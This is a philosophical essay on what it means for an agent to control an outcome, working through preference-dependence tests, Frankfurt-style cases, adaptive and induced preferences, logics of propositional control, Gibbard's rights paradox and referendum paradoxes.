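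But on this description her preference is no longer about the wine alone, so the test is unreliable. Suppose the only card on the table is a printed request for white. Ann slightly prefers red, but she loves sending cards. Overall, she prefers white with a card to red without one, so she sends the card and drinks white. If we count this as a case in which she preferred white and got it, we mistake a side effect she would rather avoid for what she wanted.

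To avoid this mistake, we have to change how much Ann likes white wine without changing how she feels about cards. The bonus allows this because it depends only on the wine. If her utility is the value of the wine minus the cost of the note, we can also read off directly how strongly she prefers one wine to another.

If writing a note lowers her utility, the same ranking of the wines can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a note lowers it by 3, and she prefers white to red by 2 with fish and by 5 with meat. She wants white with either dish, so the wine is preferentially independent of the food. But she would write if she knew that meat was coming, and would not if she knew that it was fish. If she knows only that the chance of fish is one in four, white is worth an average of ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 5 = 4.25 more to her than red, so she writes. When actions lower an agent's utility, we therefore need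 to know how much she prefers one wine to the other with each dish.

Pursuing one preference can also require an agent to give up something else they care about. Abizadeh describes a devout tyrant whose only aim is to carry out the directives of his religious adviser. The well-being of the tyrant's subjects depends entirely on what he does, but he is indifferent to it. Abizadeh concludes that the tyrant exercises immense power over their lives, because he favours his own actions and their effectiveness, and so favours the results as part of a package.

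Suppose we give the tyrant a mild preference for his subjects to prosper and leave his devotion as it was. He would still follow every directive, and his subjects would be no better off unless the adviser wished it. Only a preference strong enough to overcome his devotion would change how they live. The adviser can change how they live just by giving a different directive. Both have some control over the subjects' well-being, but the adviser can exercise it much more easily.

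### Getting one's way without acting

So far, Ann's preferences have affected the wine only through what she did. Some people get what they prefer without doing anything. In another of Abizadeh's cases, a mafia godfather's henchmen know his aims so well that they carry out his wishes before he expresses them. When a police officer is building a case against him, they kill the officer without telling the godfather. They would try to bring about whatever he wanted.

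Abizadeh calls this *elicitory* power, meaning power that an agent has independently of her intentional actions. Barry and Dowding reject the idea because they consider people who passively benefit from what others do to be lucky rather than powerful. Gilabert's definition also seems to exclude the godfather's unspoken wishes, since it requires an agent to voluntarily determine whether the outcome occurs.

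The most obvious objection to the godfather example is that his power still seems to come from his actions, since his henchmen fear him and he would punish them if they let him down. Abizadeh grants that past violence may have built the godfather's reputation, but denies that the godfather is exercising that power now. He also grants that a godfather with a standing intention to punish failure is acting, since he is keeping watch and holding back. But another godfather may never have thought about what he would do. His henchmen would serve him just as well if they merely believed that he would take revenge.

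The henchmen don't need to fear the godfather either. In one variation, he is a figurehead who cannot punish anyone. The henchmen would fall with him if a rival gang brought him down, and they find his wishes a convenient way to coordinate. In another, he is old and bedridden, the rivals are gone, and the henchmen serve him because they cannot imagine any other life. If he also can no longer speak or gesture, no action of his would change what they do, so the action condition fails even though the preference condition still holds.

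Abizadeh's best argument for calling this power compares two people in a society where most people notice how those with light skin wish to be treated, and treat them accordingly. One already has light skin. The other buys a skin-lightening cream and uses it, and people then start treating him as he wishes too. The buyer has clearly used his power to get this result. But he has only acquired, with effort, what the other person had without any, so it would be odd to say that the buyer has power over how people treat him and the other person does not.

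Barry and Dowding are still right that many benefits involve no power. If a neighbour happens to splash water on your parched garden, Abizadeh agrees that you have gained without having any power over the outcome. He would call it power only if the neighbour's actions would vary with what you wanted, for instance because she hoped to win your favour. He disagrees with Barry and Dowding about cases where that variation exists but the beneficiary does nothing to produce it.

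Abizadeh thinks much of the resistance to elicitory power comes from the view that people can be blamed only for what they choose to do. He replies that we also blame people for attitudes they didn't choose, such as taking pleasure in someone else's pain. Whoever is right about blame, there is a practical reason to recognise the godfather's elicitory power, because anyone who wants the henchmen to behave differently could try to change the godfather's mind, even if he never gives an order.

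There was a similar argument about liberty. Sen (1982), in *Liberty as Control*, assessed the idea that liberty is a form of control. In a paper the following year, which Pettit discusses, Sen argued that an adequate view of liberty cannot consider only who exercises control. His example is an unconscious patient whose doctors avoid a treatment because she would not have wanted it, although they think it would improve her chances of recovery. Her liberty is served even though the doctors make the decision.

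Sen uses "control" here only for control through choice. The preference condition corresponds to his broader notion, indirect liberty. By this definition, then, the patient does control which treatment she gets, provided the doctors would have given it had she been disposed to accept it. This differs from Sen's account mostly in vocabulary. Pettit already describes her *preference* as being in control, and a later chapter, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, connects both direct and indirect freedom with control by the agent.

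Other people sometimes act on what an agent *would* want, as when a patient is unconscious and isn't ranking treatments, or when the godfather can't have a wish about a police officer because he has never heard of him. Pettit assumes that what the patient would have chosen expresses a disposition she has now. Without this kind of assumption, the doctors would be following the wishes of an imaginary person. To test the preference condition, we then have to vary that disposition and ask whether the doctors would notice. If they are only guessing from what most patients want, she does not control her treatment, even when they guess right.

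Pettit also describes *virtual* control, in which someone leaves an arrangement alone only because it gives her what she prefers. Suppose the host pours white every evening because he likes it, and Ann says nothing because she likes it too. If her taste changed, she would write to him and he would pour red. So she controls the wine even on the evenings when she does nothing. This case is easier than the godfather's, because staying silent is one of her available actions.

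Some people, like the committee member with a veto, can secure only one result. Abizadeh borrows Goldman's case of a farmer with a machine that can make rain but can't prevent it. She needs rain today and will use the machine if necessary, but it rains anyway, so she leaves the machine idle. Abizadeh says the farmer has ensured the rain without causing it. But it would have rained even if she had wanted a dry day. She therefore controls the weather only on days that would otherwise be dry.

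In Sen's other example, the police protect his liberty by preventing street crime, because he does not want to be mugged. Pettit defends the example by assuming that citizens generally share this preference, that the police act on it, and that citizens would force the police to change if they stopped doing so. But if one citizen came to prefer unpoliced streets, the patrols would continue. At most, citizens control the policing together, and Pettit describes this kind of power as modest and collective.

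Abizadeh goes further and credits some people with power even though their own preferences have no effect. A small business owner wants low taxes, and so do hundreds of others like him. The government keeps taxes low because the others would move away if it raised them, but he would stay whatever the rate because he has family responsibilities. Abizadeh argues that the rate still varies with the owner's preferences. If small businesses came to need highly educated workers, and only higher taxes could pay for the education, he and the others would all come to prefer higher taxes, and the government would raise them.

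In this argument the economy changes first, and his preference changes along with everyone else's. If we change his preference alone, the government still sets the rate that the mobile owners want, so on the causal reading he doesn't control the rate. Abizadeh could reply that owners in the same position rarely change their minds one at a time, so we learn little about how the society works by changing one owner's preference alone. That is a good reason to think he benefits from the tax system, but Barry and Dowding can say the same by calling him lucky.

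## Cases where dependence and control come apart

Suppose the kitchen now takes orders, and Ann orders fish because she wants it. Unknown to her, an onlooker also wants her to have fish. He can tell what she is about to decide, and would have made her order fish if she had been about to order meat. As it is, he does nothing. If Ann had preferred meat, she would still have eaten fish, so by the preference condition she does not control the food. Yet she picked the dish herself and got it because she picked it.

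### The onlooker

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, used this design to attack the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. He began with a man who decides to do something, then receives a threat that would have made him do it anyway, but acts only on his original decision. One could reply that the man was still free to defy the threat, so Frankfurt replaced it with Black, who would if necessary use hypnosis, brain manipulation, or any other means to rule out an alternative. Black never has to act, and Frankfurt argues that it would be unreasonable to excuse the man because of someone who played no part in what he did.

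The backup can also be inside the agent. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) describes Matthew, who sees a child struggling in the sea and rescues it without considering anything else. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have driven him into the water. Matthew deserves praise, even though he could not have left the child to drown.

Fischer separates two kinds of control that usually occur together. A driver who steers her car to the right has *guidance control* of it. If she could also have steered it to the left, she has *regulative control* too. Suppose a fault would have made the car go right whichever way she turned the wheel. If she steers right, she still guides the car in the ordinary way, but she lacks regulative control. In *The Value of Moral Responsibility* (1999), Fischer describes agents like her as controlling their behaviour without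 having control *over* it. Ann likewise has guidance control of what she eats, but no control over it. The definition examined here concerns control over a variable.

Guidance control also involves a kind of dependence. Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that the process behind the agent's behaviour be her own and respond at least moderately to reasons. To check this for Ann, we keep her ordinary deliberation in place, give her a reason to order meat, and leave out the onlooker, because his interference would be a different process. In a causal model, we intervene to remove the backup and then check whether the food responds to Ann. This is close to the preference condition but weaker, because the process only has to respond to some of the reasons she might have for ordering meat.

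Guidance control is probably the better notion for deciding whether Ann deserves credit or blame for ordering fish. But someone who wants her to eat meat would need to persuade the onlooker, because persuading Ann would achieve nothing. The onlooker controls what she eats even on an evening when he does nothing, because if he had wanted her to have meat, he would have made sure that she did.

Abizadeh credits people with power over outcomes that would have occurred anyway, as with the farmer and her rain machine. In another of his cases, several people want a sleeping man dead before sunrise, and nobody can tell whether he is still alive. One assassin will shoot him at three o'clock whatever happens, but another kills him at half past two. Abizadeh holds that the three o'clock assassin exercises power to see to it that the man is dead, although she doesn't cause his death because she shoots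 a corpse. An act passes his test if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that would be enough for the outcome. Her shot passes because it would have been enough by itself.

Ann's order also passes this test, and unlike the assassin's shot, it causes the outcome. The onlooker ensures that she gets fish too, since he stands ready to step in. This is compatible with the verdict that only he controls the food, because Abizadeh is discussing power over a single outcome, and only the onlooker could have ensured that she got meat instead.

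The two views differ more over a variation on the godfather case. The henchmen can read the son's wishes more easily than the father's, and the two men always want the same things. In a hurry, the henchmen kill a police officer because the son wants it. If the son had not wanted it, they would have consulted the father's wishes and killed the officer anyway. Abizadeh says that the father's power secured the killing. But if we change only the father's preference, the henchmen still follow the son and the officer still dies. On that occasion, the son, not the father, controls whether the officer lives.

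### How the fish came about

Another reply is that Ann does control whether she gets fish by her own choice or because the onlooker imposes it. Frankfurt grants that something like this is "in a way up to" the man in his example. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen used the same idea to defend the principle that Frankfurt attacks.

In *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer (1982) sets out van Inwagen's defence using a voter named Jones. A computer connected to Jones's brain would make him vote for Reagan if he showed any inclination to vote for Carter, but he votes for Reagan on his own. On van Inwagen's view, events with different causes are different events, so Jones could have avoided his particular act of voting, even though he could not have avoided voting for Reagan. Van Inwagen therefore holds Jones responsible for the act but not for the fact that he voted for Reagan.

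Fischer objects that van Inwagen confuses being able to do otherwise deliberately with the possibility that something different happens. If Jones had inclined towards Carter, the computer would have caused a different vote for Reagan, but Jones would not have intended that difference. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes an even smaller alternative, the "flicker of freedom": Jones could have given the sign that sets off the device. But Frankfurt's example of such a sign is a facial twitch, which Jones would hardly do on purpose.

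We can state Fischer's objection more precisely using the action and preference conditions. Let V be how Ann comes to have fish, with the values "by her own choice" and "by the onlooker's doing". If starting to decide on meat counts as an action, V meets the action condition, because she can bring about either value. But V fails the preference condition, because she doesn't know about the onlooker and so wouldn't know how to have fish imposed on her if she preferred that. If she found out about him, she could control V by setting out to order meat whenever she wanted him to step in, but she would still have no control over the food.

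A man who does nothing can deprive Ann of control, even though the evening goes exactly as it would have gone without him. This may still seem odd, but many ordinary limits on control work the same way. If a tenant's landlord would undo any change she made to the thermostat, she doesn't control the temperature, even if she never wants to change it.

*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues, from a compatibilist position, that Frankfurt's stories should not persuade anyone to give up the view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. We don't have to settle that dispute to decide whether Ann controls the food. If the paper is right, she may not be responsible for eating fish either, whereas Frankfurt's view implies that people can be responsible for things they don't control.

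### Choices and preferences that an agent cannot form

Philosophers have often tried to explain ability with a conditional analysis, which says that a person can do something if choosing to do it would lead her to do it. Some versions replace "choosing" with "trying" or "wanting". Keith Lehrer published an objection in 1968. Suppose Ann has a bowl of red and green sweets and a phobia of red ones so severe that she cannot choose to take one. If she did choose to, she would take it. The conditional analysis therefore implies that she can take a red sweet, but she can't. Adding a requirement that she be *able* to choose it would make the analysis circular, because it would use the notion of ability to explain ability.

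The preference condition starts with what Ann prefers, before she makes a choice. Suppose she loves the taste of red sweets and would rather have one, but her phobia stops her from choosing it. Then she would not eat a red sweet even if she preferred one, so she doesn't control the colour of the sweet she eats. This is the right result, and an account that started from her choices would not give it.

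The objection applies again if the phobia stops her from *preferring* a red sweet, but nothing would stop her from taking one if she did prefer it. She then meets the preference condition for both colours, although she will never eat a red sweet.

Being unable to want something to happen doesn't generally take away an agent's control over whether it happens. A mother carrying her baby across a bridge may be unable to want to drop it, but she still controls whether it falls. Her love keeps the baby safe only because what happens to it depends on what she wants.

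A phobia seems different from a mother's love because we tend to imagine it stopping Ann from having a red sweet even if she wanted one. If it would, then changing her preference leaves the phobia in place and she fails the test. If the phobia only makes red sweets frightening, she can still have one despite the fear, just as she could write notes despite disliking it. If the phobia is just her not wanting red sweets, she is like the mother.

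Fischer discusses two cases from Alison McIntyre in which the obstacle also comes at different points. A forest ranger decides not to start a small fire that would stop a larger one from spreading. In the first case, the ranger's fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet. In the second, the fuel and matches are fine, but a neurologist would have prevented the ranger from deciding to use them if the ranger had seriously considered it. McIntyre holds the ranger responsible for failing to stop the larger fire only in the second case, because in that case the ranger would have succeeded if they had decided to try. Lehrer's objection doesn't refute her view, since she uses this conditional to explain responsibility for an omission, not to explain ability.

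The table compares these cases for the result that doesn't happen, which is a red sweet in Ann's case and a safe forest in the ranger's.

| | Could the agent prefer it? | Would the agent choose it if they preferred it? | Would they get it if they chose it? | Preference condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger with wet matches | yes | yes | no | fails |
| Ranger and neurologist | yes | no | yes | fails |
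| Phobia that blocks the choice | yes | no | yes | fails |
| Phobia that blocks the preference | no | yes | yes | holds |

The preference condition doesn't distinguish the first three cases, because in each one a different preference would not have changed the result. To give these agents control, someone would have to know what obstacle each one faced, since dry matches would help only the first ranger. In the last case, saying that Ann controls which sweet she eats is true but could mislead, because to predict what she will eat we also need to know which preferences she can form.

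### Preferences that follow what is available

Suppose a host serves only red wine and ignores every note. Ann used to prefer white, but after years at his table she has come to prefer red, so she now always gets the wine she prefers. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), lists this as one way people form preferences, in which they come to prefer what they think they can get and to disprefer what they know is impossible.

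Isaiah Berlin at first defined a person as free to the extent that nothing prevents her from satisfying her desires. He recognised a problem with this definition, which is that she could become freer by getting rid of the desires she couldn't satisfy. In 1969 he said that freedom depends instead on which doors are open to her, whether or not she wants to go through them. Pettit's prisoner who comes to like prison is a similar case.

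By Berlin's idea, Ann has no control over the wine, even though it suits her, because the host would still pour red if she preferred white this evening.

Pettit's standard of freedom rules out dependence on goodwill, so a prisoner cannot become free by charming the gaoler, just as he cannot by adapting to prison. But a prisoner who learns to like his cell has changed only his own preference, while one who charms the gaoler into opening whichever door he asks for controls which door is open for as long as the charm lasts.

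To detect adaptation, we have to *intervene* on the preference, as with the doctor's warning, rather than just observe it. Suppose the host serves white in summer and red in winter, and Ann comes to prefer whichever she has been drinking. A record of her dinners would show that the wine matched her preference. But her preference depends on the wine, not the other way round. If we made her prefer white one winter evening and changed nothing else, the host would still pour red.

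An agent can control a variable even if her preference about it adapted to a lack of choice. Suppose a new host takes over and serves whichever wine Ann asks for. Ann goes on drinking red because she now likes it, but if her taste changed back, she would ask for white and get it. The years without a choice still determine what she drinks, but they do so through her preference, and the wine now depends on that preference. She therefore controls the wine, even if we regret how she came to prefer red.

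Fischer discusses Don Locke's example of two drug addicts with irresistible desires, one who struggles against the desire and one who embraces it. Locke claims that neither is responsible for taking the drug, essentially because a contented slave is still a slave. Fischer replies that on Frankfurt's theory, the willing addict can be responsible if he takes the drug because he likes it and the irresistibility of his desire plays no part in his reasons.

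Suppose an addict's preference is what he would rather do on reflection. Then neither the willing nor the unwilling addict controls whether he takes the drug, since each would take it even if he preferred to abstain. This supports Locke's comparison with the slave. But Frankfurt may still be right about responsibility, because the willing addict's reasons can be the same as those of someone who isn't addicted.

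### Preferences that someone else produces

Bob can persuade Ann to prefer either wine, and the host pours whatever she asks for. Let B be the colour Bob wants Ann to drink, A the colour Ann prefers, and W the colour the host pours. Then A = B and W = A.

If we intervene on Ann's preference, the wine changes to match it. If we intervene on Bob's, Ann's preference changes to match his, and the wine changes to match Ann's. Ann and Bob therefore both meet the preference condition, which changes only one person's preference at a time. They couldn't both get their way if they wanted different colours. If we set Ann's preference to white and Bob's to red together, the host pours white, because Bob's preference affects the wine only through Ann's. Without such an outside intervention, they don't disagree.

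Their positions are still unequal, because Bob controls what Ann prefers and she doesn't control what he prefers. If he also checks on her before she writes, and would persuade her again if she had changed her mind, she loses control of the wine as well. An intervention on her preference would then make no difference to the wine unless it came after his last check. Bob is then in the same position as Black in Frankfurt's example.

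Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor's logic of social influence represents how one agent's choices affect what another will rationally choose. The second agent still makes a choice, and the first may influence it without changing her tastes. Suppose Ann can choose among a fine white wine worth 8 to her, a red worth 6 and a poor white worth 3. She will choose the fine white if it is available and the red if Bob takes the fine white away, so Bob can get her to drink either colour.

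Ann also still controls the colour, because she could take the poor white. But Bob has made white a worse option for her, so she would now take it only if she preferred white for its own sake by more than 3 units. Before, she got white without any such preference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes how Irving might try to get Tonya to change her plans by charming her, exaggerating the advantages of the option he prefers, or making her feel guilty. If these tactics only make her more likely to do what he wants, Irving influences her choice but doesn't control it.

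Lukes and Haglund argue that powerful people and institutions shape what others believe their interests are, through ideology and the media, and often without a deliberate strategy. They quote Thomas Frank's description of small farmers in Kansas who vote for policies that drive them off their land. Such influence may well be power in a broad sense, but the powerful control the farmers' votes only if the farmers would have voted differently had the powerful wanted them to.

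Bob can also cause Ann's preference without controlling what she drinks. The Blog of the APA notes that people form some preferences by thoughtlessly mimicking others. Suppose Ann copies Bob's taste in wine without his knowing. If he came to prefer white for himself, she would drink white too. But if he wanted *her* to drink white while he still preferred red for himself, she would still drink red. So what she drinks depends on what he prefers for himself, not on what he prefers for her. If he noticed that she was copying him, he could gain control over what she drinks by ordering white himself.

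Fischer's comparison of two neurologists is a harder case. One directly produces all of a person's desires, beliefs and decisions. The other stands by and would intervene only if a second person showed signs of deciding differently from what the neurologist wants. Fischer, who in this article uses "control" to mean the freedom to do otherwise, says neither person has control. But he calls the first person a marionette and says the second person's acts are still her own.

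Under the preference condition, the marionette can have more control than the second person. Suppose the first neurologist produces a preference for white and then leaves. If the wine would match any other preference we gave the marionette instead, the marionette controls the wine. The second person doesn't, because the neurologist standing by would correct any change.

We could avoid this result by adding a condition on where the agent's preferences come from. Fischer and Ravizza similarly require, for guidance control, that the process leading to the behaviour be the agent's own. But for control over a variable, this condition would rule out too much. Ann can control what she drinks even if she learned to like red wine from her parents. The origin of a preference matters more to other questions, such as consent. The Blog of the APA argues that some preferences formed under unjust social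 pressure can ground effective consent and others can't, depending on how the pressure produced them.

### When a new preference removes the means

Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, identified a mistake in many philosophical definitions, including John Rawls's definition of "good". Roughly, the mistake is to define something by what would happen if a condition were met, without noticing that meeting the condition could change the thing being defined. The preference condition is open to this objection if changing an agent's preference also changes what she can bring about.

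Suppose a host loves red wine and can tell which wine each guest prefers. He follows the notes from guests who also prefer red, and pours red for everyone else.

| | Ann asks for white | Ann asks for red |
|---|---|---|
| Ann likes red better | white | red |
| Ann likes white better | red | red |

Ann prefers red, so tonight she could have either colour. But if she came to prefer white, the host would ignore her note and she would get red. She therefore meets the action condition but fails the preference condition. Similarly, McIntyre's second ranger has fuel and matches that would work as long as the ranger doesn't seriously think of using them.

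One response is to hold the host's policy for tonight fixed, so that a change in Ann's preference changes only what she writes. She would then get white if she preferred it, which fits the thought that white is available to her now. But if preferences could have effects only through the agent's actions, the bedridden godfather would no longer count as controlling what his henchmen do.

It seems better to include all the effects of the new preference and conclude that Ann doesn't control the wine. She can have white only while she likes red better, which is of little use to her if her taste changes. This conclusion depends on why she would prefer white. If she wanted it only to please a friend and still liked the taste of red better, the host would follow her note and she would get white.

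An agent can also meet the preference condition without meeting the action condition. Suppose another host pours red for anyone who likes red better, whatever they write, and follows the notes of anyone who likes white better. Ann likes red better, so a note asking for white would have no effect. If she came to like white better, the same note would get her white. Her taste affects the wine through the host's policy as well as through her note, so she meets the preference condition even though changing her note alone would make no difference. She controls the wine in the sense that it depends on her taste, but while she likes red better, she couldn't get a glass of white to please a friend.

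## Several agents with interlocking preferences

Suppose Ann and Bob live next door to each other, and each can paint the front wall of their own house white or yellow. This is the simplest way to divide control among several people, since each variable is controlled by exactly one of them.

### One controller for each variable

In 2005, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge introduced a logic for such arrangements, the coalition logic of propositional control. Each variable is either true or false. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) describes the logic as giving each agent a set of variables, on the assumption that control is *exclusive* (no two agents control the same variable) and *complete* (every variable has an agent who controls it).

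In *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (2014), which covers an extension of this logic, an agent controls a variable if she can set it both to true and to false. This is the uniform action condition for a two-valued variable, because nobody else can interfere with her setting. Ann and Bob can together determine whether their walls match, but neither controls this alone, because whatever colour one paints, the other can make the walls match or clash.

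The extension also lets an agent give a variable to another agent, losing control of it. *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014) gives an example with two clients and a server. Each client has a variable it wants to be true, and the server wants to prevent both from being true at once, so the server always keeps control of one of them. Because variables can change hands, what a group controls depends on who holds which variable at the time. Only the group of all agents is sure to control something however the variables are allocated.

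### Two controllers for one variable

*A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'* (Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, 2022) drops the assumption that control is exclusive. In its model, a variable changes at the next step if and only if at least one agent who controls it tries to change it, and it changes only once even if two agents try at the same time.

Suppose Ann and Bob both control a lamp in this sense, and it is off. If Ann wants it on, she can turn it on whatever Bob does. If she wants it to stay off, she can only leave it alone, and it will come on if Bob tries to change it. Bob is in the same position, so either of them can make a change that the other can't prevent. On the definition examined here, Ann controls the lamp only when Bob is leaving it alone.

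The result is different for a staircase light with a switch at each end, because two presses cancel out. If Bob presses his switch, Ann can keep the light as it was by pressing hers. As with the contrary host's wine, each meets the state-by-state action condition but not the uniform one, because the right action depends on what the other does.

Herzig and colleagues also allow an agent to control what another agent controls or attempts. In their account of Ulysses and the sirens, Ulysses controls whether he goes to the island, but the sirens control whether he tries to. The sirens could therefore bring him there, as Bob could get Ann to drink white by changing her taste. Ulysses prevents this by having himself tied to the mast, so he no longer controls whether he goes. When the sirens make him want to swim to the island, his wish has no effect.

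An agent can also affect another agent's variable without changing what that agent wants. In another of their examples, one agent controls the heating and a second controls a window, which is open. To save energy, the second agent wants the window closed if the heating is on, and otherwise doesn't care. If the second agent is rational, the first can get the window closed by turning on the heating.

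This gives the first agent influence over the window but not yet control, because leaving the heating off gives the second agent no reason to keep the window open. If the second agent wanted the window closed when the heating was on and open when it was off, the first agent would control the window too, although the first agent could have it open only with the heating off.

### Gibbard's circle

Now suppose Ann wants the two walls to be the same colour and Bob wants them to be different. Both preferences are conditional, since the colour each wants for their own wall depends on the colour of the other's. In 1974 Allan Gibbard showed that preferences like these create a problem for a natural way of describing people's rights over their own affairs.

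The description uses a *social ranking*, which orders the outcomes for Ann and Bob taken together. To respect each person's say over their own wall, we might adopt this rule: if two outcomes differ only in one person's wall, the social ranking follows that person's preference between them. With Ann's wall written first, the rule gives:

- (white, white) above (yellow, white), because only Ann's wall differs and she wants the walls alike.
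- (yellow, white) above (yellow, yellow), because only Bob's wall differs and he wants them different.
- (yellow, yellow) above (white, yellow), by Ann's preference.
- (white, yellow) above (white, white), by Bob's preference.

The ranking is circular, so every outcome has another above it. For example, if both walls start white, Bob repaints his yellow, Ann repaints hers to match, Bob repaints his white, and Ann repaints hers white too.

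The circle can occur only if both people's preferences are conditional. Ann's wall changes from white to yellow at one step and back to white at another. Each outcome ranks above the next, so she must prefer white at the first of these steps and yellow at the second. This would be impossible if she preferred white whatever Bob did. The same argument applies to Bob.

For example, if Ann always prefers white but Bob still wants the walls to differ, the rule ranks (white, yellow) first, then (white, white), (yellow, white) and (yellow, yellow). Conditional preferences that agree don't produce a circle either. If Ann and Bob both want their walls to match, the two matching outcomes rank above the two clashing ones.

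### Restricting the rule to unconditional preferences

Gibbard considered limiting the rule to unconditional preferences. Ann's preference would then decide between outcomes that differ only in the colour of her wall if she wanted the same colour whatever Bob did, that is, if her wall were preferentially independent of his. This restriction removes the circle, by the argument above.

The restriction seems too strong. Ann can still paint her wall as she likes when she cares about Bob's colour, and it would be odd if she lost the right to choose because she wanted to match her neighbour.

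The preference condition doesn't have this consequence. Ann would paint her wall either colour, whatever Bob did, if the bonus for that colour were large enough, so she controls it. Bob controls his wall for the same reason, and the two claims are compatible. The test uses unconditional preferences, even though Ann's and Bob's actual preferences may depend on each other's choices.

Even unconditional preferences can lead to a result that is worse for everyone than an available alternative. Suppose Ann gets 1 unit of utility if her own wall is white and 3 if Bob's is white, and Bob gets 1 if his own wall is yellow and 3 if Ann's is yellow. Each paints their own wall the colour they prefer, so Ann's is white, Bob's is yellow, and each gets 1. Both would get 3 if Ann's wall were yellow and Bob's were white.

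This is a version of an earlier paradox of Sen's, which Pattanaik and Xu (2006) retell in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*. Two people have one copy of a book between them. The first most wants the second to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and he thinks it would be a waste if nobody did. The second thinks it's a terrible book that nobody should read, but he would rather read it himself than let the first read it.

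If each person's preference decides between his reading the book and nobody reading it, the first person reads it, even though both would rather the second person read it. Letting people decide their own affairs therefore conflicts with the *Pareto principle*, under which society should not choose an outcome if everyone prefers another available one.

*Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni 1976) discusses Gibbard's final proposal, a system of rights meant to avoid this conflict. Ann and Bob could also avoid it by swapping control of the colours of their walls. Ann would then paint Bob's wall white, Bob would paint Ann's yellow, and each would get 3.

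### Rights as permitted actions

Another reply is to give up the idea that a right lets someone's preference decide between whole outcomes. Robert Nozick, Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden, and later Wulf Gaertner, Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, describe rights using a *game form*, which specifies what each person can do and what outcome results from each combination of actions, but not what anyone prefers. On this view, Ann has a right over her wall if she is permitted to paint it either colour and nobody else is permitted to stop her or punish her for it.

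Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argue for this view with two people who choose white or blue shirts. The example works equally well with the walls. Suppose Ann and Bob rank the outcomes as follows, with Ann's wall first:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Best | (white, white) | (white, yellow) |
| Second | (yellow, yellow) | (yellow, white) |
| Third | (white, yellow) | (white, white) |
| Worst | (yellow, white) | (yellow, yellow) |

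Ann and Bob paint at the same time, and neither knows anything about the other's preferences. Both are cautious, so each picks the colour whose worst possible result is less bad. For each of them, the worst possible result of painting white is their third choice, and the worst possible result of painting yellow is their last choice, so both paint their walls white.

The outcome is (white, white), although Bob prefers (white, yellow), which differs only in the colour of his own wall. Under the rule behind Gibbard's circle, society should not have chosen (white, white). But nobody stopped Bob from painting his wall yellow, so it is hard to see how anyone violated his right to choose the colour.

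If both had been optimistic, each would have picked the colour that could lead to their favourite outcome. Ann would still have chosen white, but Bob would have chosen yellow, even though their preferences and options were the same as before. Pattanaik and Xu conclude that such rights are difficult to describe by a rule that goes straight from people's preferences to a social choice.

They also identify a weaker requirement that fits the example. Suppose Ann's wall is already white and Bob knows it, so the only possible outcomes are (white, white) and (white, yellow). If Bob is free to paint, he will bring about whichever he prefers. The rule behind the circle also requires that the outcome he rejects here be rejected when Ann's wall is not yet settled. It is reasonable to expect this consistency from a single planner, but not from several people who choose separately.

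On the game-form view, Ann controls the colour of her wall but not the pair of colours. Her control over whether the walls match depends on the order of painting. If she can see Bob's wall before she paints her own, she can choose whether to match it. If they paint at the same time, neither can guarantee a match or a clash.

Pattanaik and Xu doubt that a game form can describe every right without mentioning motives. The right to practise one's religion forbids an employer from firing a Muslim employee because she is a Muslim, but not from firing her for other reasons. A list of permitted actions can't distinguish these cases unless it refers to the employer's reasons.

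Some rights also involve no action by their holders. For example, the right not to be arrested without a warrant protects people whatever they do. Sen's example of an unconscious patient whose doctors follow her wishes is similar.

In 1992 Sen restated his account in terms of social choice and kept the link between preferences and outcomes. His account requires only that someone with a right be decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. This requirement alone doesn't produce Gibbard's circle, which uses four pairs, but cautious choices can still violate it. If Bob's one pair is (white, white) and (white, yellow), the example above already violates it. If his pair is the other one that differs only in his wall, we can construct a similar example by changing the preferences.

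Sen's account therefore covers people who can't act, but it is too demanding for people who act without knowing what others will do. The preference condition avoids this problem for the walls because it concerns the colour of Bob's wall rather than the pair of colours. If yellow were better for him whatever Ann did, he would paint his wall yellow without needing to know what she would choose.

### A referendum that everyone loses

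Voters often have conditional preferences. In an example from *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018), a voter supports a property tax increase only if a proposal to improve the roads also passes. A voter's preferences are *separable* if what the voter wants on any set of questions doesn't depend on the results of the others. Voters can't express preferences that aren't separable on a ballot that only asks for a yes or no on each proposal.

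Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that when preferences are not separable, majority voting can select the outcome that everyone ranks last. The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* gives the example of three roommates voting on whether to buy a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. They like all three ideas, but each secretly believes that the three of them can't afford everything.

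Suppose each roommate's first choice is to buy the item he suggested and one other, and all three rank buying everything last. If they vote for their first choices, the votes are:

| | Grill | Foosball table | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | yes | yes | no |
| Mike | no | yes | yes |
| Pete | yes | no | yes |
| Result | yes | yes | yes |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one, so they buy everything.

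Given how the others voted, Dave could have stopped the grill, the table, or both by changing his vote, but not the internet. So he could have had any of four outcomes, and the vote produced the one he liked least. Mike and Pete also each got the outcome they liked least of the four available to them.

The roommates could have avoided buying everything if they had known how the others would vote, but only if they didn't all react at once. If each had voted only for his own suggestion, they would have bought nothing, which would still have been better for all of them than buying everything.

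The example assumes that people vote for their favourite combination. In *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, Xia, Lang and Ying call this voting "optimistically". They consider it arbitrary, though they note that experiments give it some support. A voter whose favourite combination includes a proposal might oppose that proposal in most other circumstances, and would vote for it only if she was very optimistic about the other results.

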